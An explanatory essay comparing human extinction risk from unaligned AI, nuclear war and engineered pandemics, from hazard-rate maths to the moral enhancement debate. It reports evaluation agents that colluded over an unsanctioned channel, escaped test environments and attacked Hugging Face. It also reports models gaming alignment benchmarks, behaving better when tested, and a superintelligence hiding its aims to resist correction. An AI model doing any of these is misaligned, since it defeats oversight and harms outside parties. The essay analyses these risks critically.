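# Extinction risk from unaligned AI compared with nuclear war and engineered pandemics: how likely, how soon and how urgent

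## What an extinction risk is and how risk over time is measured

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Until the arrival of nuclear weapons in 1945, only nature could have caused it, through an asteroid, a giant volcanic eruption or a disease. Researchers now also worry about engineered pandemics, which start from pathogens that people have deliberately altered or designed, and about artificial intelligence (AI) whose goals conflict with human ones. They disagree about which of these dangers is most likely to kill everyone, how soon it could do so, and how urgently people should act. Some of that disagreement is about the facts, but some arises because people use one word for several outcomes or compare a yearly risk with the risk over a whole century.

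### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

An extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in every environment where people live, and leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, to cause extinction.

"Existential catastrophe" is a wider term than "extinction". Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The second part of this definition includes futures in which humans survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes two of them: an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment,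 in which humans lose all real influence over the long-term future but may still live comfortably. A global catastrophe kills or harms people worldwide but leaves humanity able to recover. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza were global catastrophes, and Bostrom points out that they scarcely register on a graph of world population.

One event can fall under any of these headings. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think the bigger difference was between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because killing everyone would also prevent all of later human history.

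If the 99% war happened today, about 80 million people would survive, and how we classify the war would depend on what happened to them and their descendants. If they rebuilt, even after several centuries, the war would be a global catastrophe, the worst on record. If people lived on but never regained anything like their former prospects, it would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. If the survivors dwindled and the last of them died fifty years later, it would be extinction. Bostrom guesses that survivors would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who calls such a war existential needs to explain why recovery would fail.

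Even careful people mix these terms up. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, extinction means no survivors and no recovery. Leigh puts its odds at 1 in 6 over the coming century, citing the philosopher Toby Ord. But Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and outcomes that leave people alive, so the matching figure for extinction can't be higher and may be much lower.

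### Unaligned AI and superintelligence

Unaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not endorse. It need not be conscious or hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that a system might seek resources, continued operation or freedom of action because these help with whatever task it has, though they add that not every capable system must behave this way. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, quotes an older definition that explicitly includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A weak system can be unaligned and do little damage, and a superintelligence could in principle be aligned. The argument that AI could cause extinction is mostly about systems that are both superintelligent and unaligned.

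### Turning a century's risk into a yearly rate

The hazard rate is the chance that a disaster happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. The unit can also be a month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of slowing AI development, gives the standard conversion. Add up the hazard over the whole period and call the total H. The probability that the disaster strikes at some point in the period is then

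P = 1 − e^(−H),

where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. It comes out below 12% because an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so the months after it add nothing.

A risk over a century can also be converted into a yearly risk. If the risk over the century is 1 in 6, the chance of getting through it is 5/6. If every year is equally dangerous, the chance of getting through any one year is the hundredth root of 5/6, or 0.9982, which leaves a yearly risk of about 0.18%, roughly 1 in 550. Simply dividing 16.7% by 100 gives nearly the same answer, 0.17%, but division is much less accurate when the risk is large. Gan uses an illustrative 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI during an 18-month burst of progress. Division would give a risk of 4.2% a month, but the correct figure at a constant rate is 7.4%.

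A bigger problem is the phrase "if every year is equally dangerous". Here is the same 1 in 6, spread over the century in different ways:

| When the danger falls | Yearly chance while it lasts | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the century | 0.18% | 1.8% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| Entirely in the first decade | 1.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
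| Entirely in the sixth decade | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |

Applying the century figure as 0.18% a year to the next ten years would understate the risk by a factor of nine in the second row and place it several decades too early in the third. A century estimate alone doesn't show which row applies.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) plots the hazard rate against time, and the area under the curve is H. If the hazard rate always stays above some fixed level greater than zero, the area grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. At a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity has a 16% chance of lasting a thousand years. So people who think the present is very dangerous but hope for a long future have to believe that the danger is temporary, a "time of perils".

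That belief needs an argument. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises the habit of calculating with cumulative risk when the risk in a particular period is what matters. This complaint is serious because, on the numbers above, if all ten centuries carry a 1 in 6 risk, eliminating this century's risk raises the thousand-year chance of survival only from 16% to 19%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that writers have mostly asserted the time of perils without much defence. They defend it on economic grounds, arguing that as societies grow richer they become willing to give up more consumption for safety, which could lower the hazard.

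### State risk and transition risk

Whether a risk is spread over time or concentrated in a short period depends on what causes it. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separated state risks from transition risks, which some writers call step risks. A state risk continues for as long as a situation lasts. Nuclear war is a state risk because each year that countries keep nuclear arsenals adds to the chance that they will be used. A roughly constant hazard rate is a tolerable first approximation for nuclear war, although the real rate surely jumps in a crisis.

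A transition risk comes from passing through a change, such as building the first superintelligence. McAleese describes this risk as a spike that climbs steeply during or just after the event and then stops, either because the catastrophe has happened or because an aligned superintelligence now protects humanity from everything else. It is a large assumption that a superintelligence would provide this protection. The total risk depends on how the transition goes. According to the EA Forum encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk*, it does not in general depend on how long the transition takes, which is why the distinction matters so much in arguments about delaying AI.

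In Gan's model, however, AI poses both a state risk and a transition risk. Each month that a model of a given ability is in use adds some danger, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Each advance to a stronger model adds further danger, which depends on how far ability rises and not on how fast. The EA Forum entry also infers that most existential risk must come from transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made risks are a much larger group. That inference is weak, because nuclear war is human-made but is clearly a state risk.

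### The natural background rate

Natural dangers are state risks with a very long record. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humanity has survived to put an upper limit on the total extinction risk from these dangers. This method includes hazards nobody has thought of, which adding up the separate probabilities of asteroids, eruptions and other known hazards would miss.

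*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat anything higher as ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 that chance is one in ten, and they conclude with modest confidence that the true rate is lower still. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the same one-in-ten standard gives a limit of 1 in 870,000. Over a century these upper limits come to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and the real risk could be far lower.

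If the rate varied, the same calculation would still limit its average, so assuming a constant rate is not a serious weakness. But the bound does require natural dangers to be no worse now than they were for our ancestors. A larger and more widespread population probably makes them milder, but modern travel could spread a disease that would once have died out locally, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the danger at least 14 times, or 870 times on the strictest bound, in which case most of the risk would be human-made.

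The harder objection is survivorship bias. If extinction rates were very high, nearly every species like ours would die out before learning to date fossils. The rare exceptions, perhaps including humans, would still see an unbroken record of survival in their past.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a second event to the model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past. In their first version, this event happens by chance at a constant rate, and the bias is small. Even if science took billions of years to arrive on average, the bounds would shift by less than a factor of two. This is because a species at high risk of extinction has to develop science quickly if it is to develop it at all. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years or so, the few species that reached science would typically have done so in about 1,000 years, and their past would be much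 shorter than ours.

Two further versions, one with a chance that rises over time and one with several steps in sequence, give similar answers unless their settings make early science almost impossible. The fourth version breaks the argument by assuming that science always takes a fixed time. If that time is 195,000 years, for example, every species that can ask the question has a long record, so 200,000 years of survival carries almost no information. The paper rejects this version because it leaves no room for luck. It cites art and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is decent evidence that the timing could vary, though it concerns art and tools rather than the science needed to date fossils. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) goes further and argues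 that catastrophes nobody could have lived to observe do not bias such estimates.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion and is useful here because it depends much less on humans having survived. Asteroids at least 5 km wide strike about once every six million years, and the fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. The highest extinction rate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is equivalent to about 1 in 556,000 a year for a typical species. That is well within both bounds drawn from *Homo sapiens* but slightly above 1 in 870,000, which is a reason to rely on the looser figures. Very large volcanic eruptions come closest to being an exception, because one estimate is that they happen every 17,000 years, which is close to the loosest bound. But the most severe eruption of the past two million years was 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found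 communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after it.

### Why the record does not cover dangers that began after 1945

The bound on natural extinction risk is strong because humanity has survived natural risks for 200,000 years. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81. By the same one-in-ten standard that gave 1 in 87,000 for natural risk, 81 years of survival rule out only extinction rates above about 2.8% a year, which would mean a 94% chance of extinction within a century. If the true rate were 0.18% a year, the figure worked out above for a 1 in 6 risk per century, humanity would still have had an 86% chance of surviving to 2026, so its survival is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

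A new danger can also exceed the natural rate even if it is very unlikely to cause extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest upper bound on the natural rate. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an illustrative assumption, Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement, and 1962 was not a typical year.

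For engineered pathogens the record is even less useful, because the tools keep improving, and a decade without a catastrophe while tools were weaker is poor evidence about stronger ones. For the first superintelligence there is no record at all, because a transition risk does not arise until the transition begins. Bostrom concludes that humanity's long survival gives no strong grounds for optimism about threats of this sort. It gives no grounds for pessimism either. A danger without a track record may be large or negligible, so estimates of it have to come from other evidence.

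## The case that unaligned AI could end humanity within years

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the case that one could kill everyone rests mostly on reasoning about how such a system would behave. The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), they argue that if any company or government builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. Many people who share the worry are much less certain of the outcome.

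### From the 2023 statement to the warnings of September 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Lajoie and Sridhar, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, object to the focus on extinction but grant that some of the field's top experts signed. The statement gives no probability or date and doesn't rank the three dangers, so someone who thought AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone by 2100 could have signed it.

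The warnings of September 2026 were far more specific. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." He told the BBC that without a slowdown there is a strong chance that "we could all die in the immediate future" (quoted in LaBossiere, 2026, *Will AI Kill Us All?*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and added that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

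Hubinger's 10%, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1.05% a year, roughly six times the yearly rate implied by Ord's 1 in 6 per century. Unlike Ord's figure, Hubinger's is for extinction alone.

These are personal judgements. In a rebuttal titled *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) credits Coxon with showing what people inside the companies think, but calls some of Coxon's claims speculative and some outside his expertise. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

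Some readers suspected a sales pitch, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. LaBossiere adds that frightening governments into regulation could help large AI companies keep out smaller rivals. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't fit Coxon well, because he had just quit. Nor does it fit the 42 mathematicians, all Fellows of the Royal Society, who wrote to the society's president that month. Green (2026) explains in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see the speed of AI development for themselves and find it very worrying. The mathematician Terence Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the AI industry.

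### The five steps of the argument

None of this shows that the worry is correct. For that we need the argument itself, which has five steps:

1. Developers can build superintelligence soon.
2. Present training methods do not reliably give it the goals its makers intend.
3. Most of the goals it might have instead would give it reason to gain resources and resist correction.
4. It would out-plan any human defence.
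5. The first failure would leave nobody able to try again.

**Superintelligence soon.** Yudkowsky and Soares say much more about what happens once somebody builds superintelligence than about when that will be. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think loss of control is easy to predict, but the abilities AI will have even a few years from now are hard to imagine. The claim that AI could end humanity within years therefore needs separate support. People who expect superintelligence soon point to the pace of recent progress and to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. There is already some evidence of this self-improvement. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined private data from Anthropic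 and thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

**Training does not specify a model's goals.** Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a modern AI model until its outputs score well. Developers do not write a goal into the model, and nobody can reliably tell from the numbers what it will aim at in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown rather than crafted.

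Many different aims produce the same good behaviour during training. A model that aims to help people and a model that aims to get high scores will give the same answer to most test questions. They behave differently when the second model finds a way to score well without helping. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced creatures that enjoy sex and sugar. Once those creatures were clever enough, they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners, which satisfy those desires without helping them leave descendants.

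The analogy isn't perfect, because developers can test and retrain a model, while evolution had no foresight. But testing helps only if the tests can distinguish the two models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when a model does well on the companies' alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to game them. A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

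Although most wrong goals sound harmless, the usual argument is that an AI system pursuing one would become dangerous because money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both would be satisfied if everything were a red cube, yet each has reason to control anything that gives leverage over the outcome, which could mean all the resources there are. A system that pursues its goal well enough will also try to stop people from changing that goal, because the original goal would then probably go unachieved.

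This reasoning works best for a utility maximiser, a system that always takes whatever action leads to the most of what it values. An AI that books a flight and then stops may be very different, with the goal of booking the flight but no goal of controlling the airline. How closely real systems will resemble maximisers is one of the main points in dispute.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that in a conflict, a superintelligence would out-plan human defences as decisively as a modern chess program beats the best human player. They think humanity would be like a novice who can't say which moves will beat him but can be quite sure of losing.

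The chess comparison somewhat overstates the case, however, because both sides start with equal pieces and see the whole board. In a real conflict, people would start with the power stations, the factories and the armies, and a person with a big enough head start in pieces can beat the best chess program. Advocates reply that a superintelligence could choose when the conflict began, and cooperate until people had given it the money, access and machinery it needed. That is a good reply, but it relies on the system hiding its aims for a long time from people who are looking for them and may be using other AI systems to help. It is also unclear whether any physical method could then kill every human.

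Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method stops working once an AI can overpower humanity. They argue that people can survive and learn from the failures of weaker systems, but wouldn't survive a serious failure of one that powerful. People would therefore have to make it safe on the first try, having tested their methods only on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve after launch.

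The more the systems before that point differ from those after it, the more this should worry you. Lessons from one generation of models should mostly carry over to the next if ability grows smoothly, but they may not if it jumps. Anthropic concedes in its own report that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Losing control of AI would also not necessarily lead to human extinction. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would mean losing control of it permanently. He wrote that "most people could die" as a result. That would be an existential catastrophe, but his wording allows for survivors. Anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct also has to show that the AI would have both the means and a reason to kill the remaining people.

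### The objection that AI has no wants

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, used to reject the argument at a step before the question of resources. In January 2025 he recorded a conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls that his main objection at the time was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us, and he was not convinced that it would have any. Others still hold this view. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers "nothing much".

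Proponents reply that the argument doesn't require AI to feel desire. A chess program can beat people without wanting to win in that sense. It protects its queen, and when its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another. Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" to describe a system that steers towards a result and finds another route when something is in the way. Companies are deliberately training AI to do this, because customers pay for assistants that get a job done despite obstacles.

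I think the reply answers Gowers's original objection, but a narrower one still stands. The chess program never tries to stop its owner from switching it off, because its calculations cover only the board. A more general AI could likewise be very good at each task it receives and have no aim that lasts from one task to the next. The advocates' argument that an AI which steers towards results will fight us for resources works only if the steering extends over long periods and into the world outside the task.

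By October 2026 Gowers regarded his earlier objections as "layer-1 arguments", the ones that come to mind first and already have well-known rejoinders. He read the book within a day and found it better than its reviews had led him to expect. He says he is still far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, but he wants people who dismiss the risk for layer-1 reasons to deal with the rejoinders. Kraus (2025) reaches roughly the same position in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

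### How the steps multiply

The argument works only if all five steps hold. If we estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones are true, we can multiply the five numbers to get the probability of the conclusion. For simplicity, the table gives every step the same probability. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | Probability that all five hold |
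|---|---|
| 39% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3.1% |
| 63% | 9.9% |
| 75% | 23.7% |
| 88% | 52.8% |

From the top row to the bottom, the probability of each step slightly more than doubles, while the total rises almost sixtyfold. Raising every step from just 60% to 70% more than doubles the total, from 7.8% to 16.8%. This helps to explain how well-informed people can reach answers as far apart as 1% and 50% without anyone thinking that any step is absurd or certain. It also makes Hubinger's 10% less surprising, because a person could reach it by thinking each step somewhat more likely than not.

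Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can make an estimate too high or too low. With enough steps, almost anything looks improbable if we give each one a moderate probability out of habit. If we split each of the five steps in two and assign 63% to all ten, the estimate drops from 10% to 1%, although we have learned nothing new. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

The steps also tend to be correlated. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a dangerous world, where each of the five steps has a 90% probability, or a fairly safe one, where each has 40%. The average for a step is 65%, and multiplying five of those together gives 12%. The correct answer is 30%, because the chance of all five steps happening is 59% in the dangerous world and 1% in the safer one. Someone who estimates the later steps without assuming that the earlier ones have happened will therefore underestimate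 the risk. Someone who finds the story vivid may make the opposite mistake and give every step 90% without asking what evidence supports it.

### What advocates say sets AI apart from a bomb or a virus

Coxon's claim that no other activity is as dangerous needs more than a high probability to support it. Advocates usually also argue that AI is a different kind of threat, partly because it could adapt to whatever people do against it. A warhead can't respond to shelters, and a virus evolves without anticipating next year's vaccine, but an AI could read the plans for containing it and prepare for them. A published reply to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical paper on how humanity might avoid destruction by AI, notes that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires the two sides to be roughly comparable in power. A superintelligence might be too powerful for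 humans to deter.

A second difference is that AI companies earn more as their systems become more capable and more independent, which are the properties the argument depends on, whereas no company earns more by making its warheads more likely to go off. Profit also motivates some safety work, because customers don't want an assistant that breaks into other people's computers. But it gives companies much less reason to fix a fault that would appear only in a system smarter than its makers, since no customer would notice it beforehand.

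Advocates also say that an AI disaster might not stop short of extinction. A nuclear war ends when the warheads run out or the governments collapse, and an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. The survivors of Parfit's 99% war would face hunger and fallout, but nothing would still be trying to kill them. An unaligned superintelligence would still be pursuing the same goals after the first disaster, with fewer people able to stop it.

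This last difference matters most for extinction and is also the most speculative. A persistent opponent could kill the people who survived a first attack, but it would do so only if it had a reason to. A system with secure control of everything it needed might ignore scattered survivors, or it might kill them as a side effect of using the land and energy they depend on. Advocates think the second outcome is likely.

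### What present systems show

The strongest recent evidence about AI goals comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reported that coordination let the agents pursue goals that none of them could have reached alone.

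This directly supports two steps of the argument. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack another company, so training had not given them the goals their makers intended. And even an aim as ordinary as doing well on a test gave them a reason to seek access to other people's systems. The incident also weakens the objection that AI doesn't want anything, at least in the behavioural sense, since the agents kept working towards a result for several days and went well outside the task OpenAI had set.

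It supports the other steps much less. The agents were in a test of hacking ability, so breaking into things was close to what OpenAI had asked of them, and wanting to learn how a test is scored is very different from planning to take over the world. Their coordination was also discovered, which gave people a chance to try again. Investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) set out new security, monitoring and alignment measures.

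*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, weeks before the breakout, OpenAI had seen signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, and had failed to act on them. Those signs were arguably a first warning, and OpenAI's failure to act on them counts against the hope that small failures will teach developers enough in time.

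The evidence suggests that current models pose a low overall risk. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own models in August, though with less confidence than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating for dangerous misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

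METR then reviewed that part of the company's report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

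The reason for the low rating matters more here than the rating. If models were safe because training had given them good goals, each new generation that behaved well would be some evidence against the argument. But if they are safe mainly because they can't yet do catastrophic harm, their record is little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, and this kind of safety shrinks as models improve. This doesn't mean the next generation will be dangerous, because limited ability can hide good goals as easily as bad ones. METR found that the evidence isn't yet enough to determine which it is hiding.

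Cotra says the science of loss-of-control risk is at an early stage, with no settled method for measuring whether a more powerful system would try to escape human control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk, even over a period of months. Since the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

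## The case that the danger comes from human traits

The argument about unaligned AI attributes the danger to a machine's goals, whereas an older argument attributes it to traits that humans had long before 1945: aggression, loyalty to their own group, short-term thinking, a craving for status and indifference to large numbers of strangers. On this view, technology only supplies the means of destroying humanity. If this is right, ranking AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics is less useful than it looks, because eliminating the top-ranked threat would leave the same people to misuse the next invention.

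### From the hydrogen bomb to "technological adolescence"

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made an early version of this case in "Man's Peril", a BBC radio broadcast of 23 December 1954. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* calls it the most celebrated of his many broadcasts. The following July, Russell and Einstein (1955) warned in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They thought the world might recover within a few centuries from the loss of London, New York and Moscow. They feared for the species because radioactive dust could drift far beyond the cities and kill most people slowly.

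Much of the manifesto is about how people think. Russell and Einstein asked readers to set aside their feelings about communism and consider themselves only as members of a biological species. They suspected that "mankind" was too vague a word to make people grasp that they and their grandchildren were in danger. They also thought a ban on the bomb would not be enough, because once a war began both sides would start making hydrogen bombs, whatever they had promised in peacetime. They concluded that war itself had to end. Their argument already outlines the claim that the danger comes from human traits, since people who still settle their quarrels by fighting will rebuild any weapon they have given up.

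A more hopeful version of the argument describes a dangerous stage that humanity may outgrow, rather than a permanent defect. In the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Toby Ord, the philosopher who made the 1 in 6 estimate, calls this stage the Precipice. He dates its start to the first atomic test in 1945, when humanity's power to destroy itself outran its wisdom and restraint. He expects it to last no more than a few centuries, because people will either learn self-control or succumb to the accumulating risk.

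Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published the 38-page essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He writes that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield it. He still thinks humanity's odds of coming through are good.

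These writers don't all blame the same thing. Institutions can mature within years, and a society can learn restraint in a generation or two, but evolved dispositions hardly change in that time. Blaming immature institutions is therefore much less bleak than blaming human nature, which is what the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu do.

### Persson and Savulescu on minds adapted to small groups

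They first argued for it in a 2008 paper on the perils of cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs, implants or genetic changes that would make people cleverer. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the paper's five claims. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. As science advances, small groups and even single people become able to harm millions. In a population as large as ours, some people will want to do this, even if only a tiny fraction. Nobody can yet improve human morality enough to prevent it, or is likely to soon. So scientific progress makes things worse in one respect, and making scientists cleverer adds to the danger until someone finds an effective way of making people morally better.

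That argument mostly blames a few wicked people, but Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Unfit for the future*, extended the blame to everyone else. They point out that for most of human history people lived in groups of no more than about 150, with tools that could shape only a few acres, and that human morality adapted to that life. People feel worse about causing harm than about failing to help. They care about family and friends, mistrust strangers and discount the distant future. They also feel less responsible for a harm when many others are causing it too.

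These habits stopped people in a village from hurting one another fairly well. They work much less well against climate change, which along with war was Savulescu and Persson's main concern in 2012. The harm from each driver's emissions is too small to notice, comes decades later and falls mainly on strangers, so drivers feel none of the guilt that would stop them from poisoning a neighbour's well.

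Savulescu and Persson do not expect democracy to correct for this. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be right. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a bias towards the near and the familiar lowers each voter's chance of being right to 49%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. The theorem assumes that voters err independently, and people with a shared bias may not, so both 98% figures may be too high.

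Persson and Savulescu (2012) conclude from this that moral enhancement is urgent. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of their book, they judge that moral education, one form of enhancement, has had modest results in the 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers. A person can quickly learn to operate a powerful machine, but every generation has to learn morality afresh and can lose it fast, as people did in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They therefore want research into drugs, genetic engineering and other biomedical methods that could strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

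Persson and Savulescu's evidence that biomedical methods could change these traits includes a study of twins playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. Identical twins made strikingly similar offers and had similar limits on what they would accept, but fraternal twins did not. This suggests that genes influence people's sense of fairness. It doesn't show that anyone could safely change that sense, let alone make people care about strangers on other continents. Persson and Savulescu accept that the research is in its infancy. In *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* they added that biomedical methods would be no "magic bullet" and would have to work alongside cultural and social measures.

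### Whether harming is easier than helping

Harris calls the first of the five claims "totally implausible". Persson and Savulescu had cited the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which one man killed 32 people within minutes, and said that a person can almost never save 32 lives that quickly. Harris replies that anyone who raises the alarm in a burning school may save that many. In December 2009 a passenger overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board, and probably saved them all.

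Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that a rescuer has to be in the right place when a threat already exists, and most people never are, whereas anyone with a car in a city could drive into a crowd on any day. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which stands only while nearly every card is in place and falls when someone removes one. They also think no benefit is as large as the worst harms. A superpower could use its nuclear weapons to make worthwhile life on this planet impossible for ever, which they call Ultimate Harm, but nobody could guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever.

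Their argument about opportunity is clearly the stronger one, but opportunity is only part of the danger. Millions of drivers pass crowds every day, and almost none swerve into them. The comparison with a house of cards also fits one person better than a species. Humanity consists of thousands of separate communities, and destroying one does not bring down the rest. So the asymmetry helps explain why mass murder is possible, but it does not show that extinction is easy.

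The asymmetry matters even when nobody intends harm. Replying to the philosopher William MacAskill in *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) grant that humans rarely harm others as an end in itself, but argue that if harming is easier than helping, the accidental effects of what people do are more likely to be bad than good.

### Objections to moral enhancement

Harris's best-known objection is about freedom. He borrows a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that doing right has no merit if a person could not have done wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that people would remain free on either view of freedom. If freedom is compatible with our choices having causes, a treatment that strengthens good motives leaves people as free as those who are naturally good. If freedom requires choices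 without sufficient causes, no treatment could fully control those choices.

This is a good answer to Harris, but it doesn't address a political objection. In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow argues that those who enhance others would hold power over them, and that people can be unfree under such power even if it is never used. He thinks any technology for shaping people's dispositions is much more likely to be used for bad purposes than good ones. The worry is hard to dismiss because Persson and Savulescu concluded in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory.

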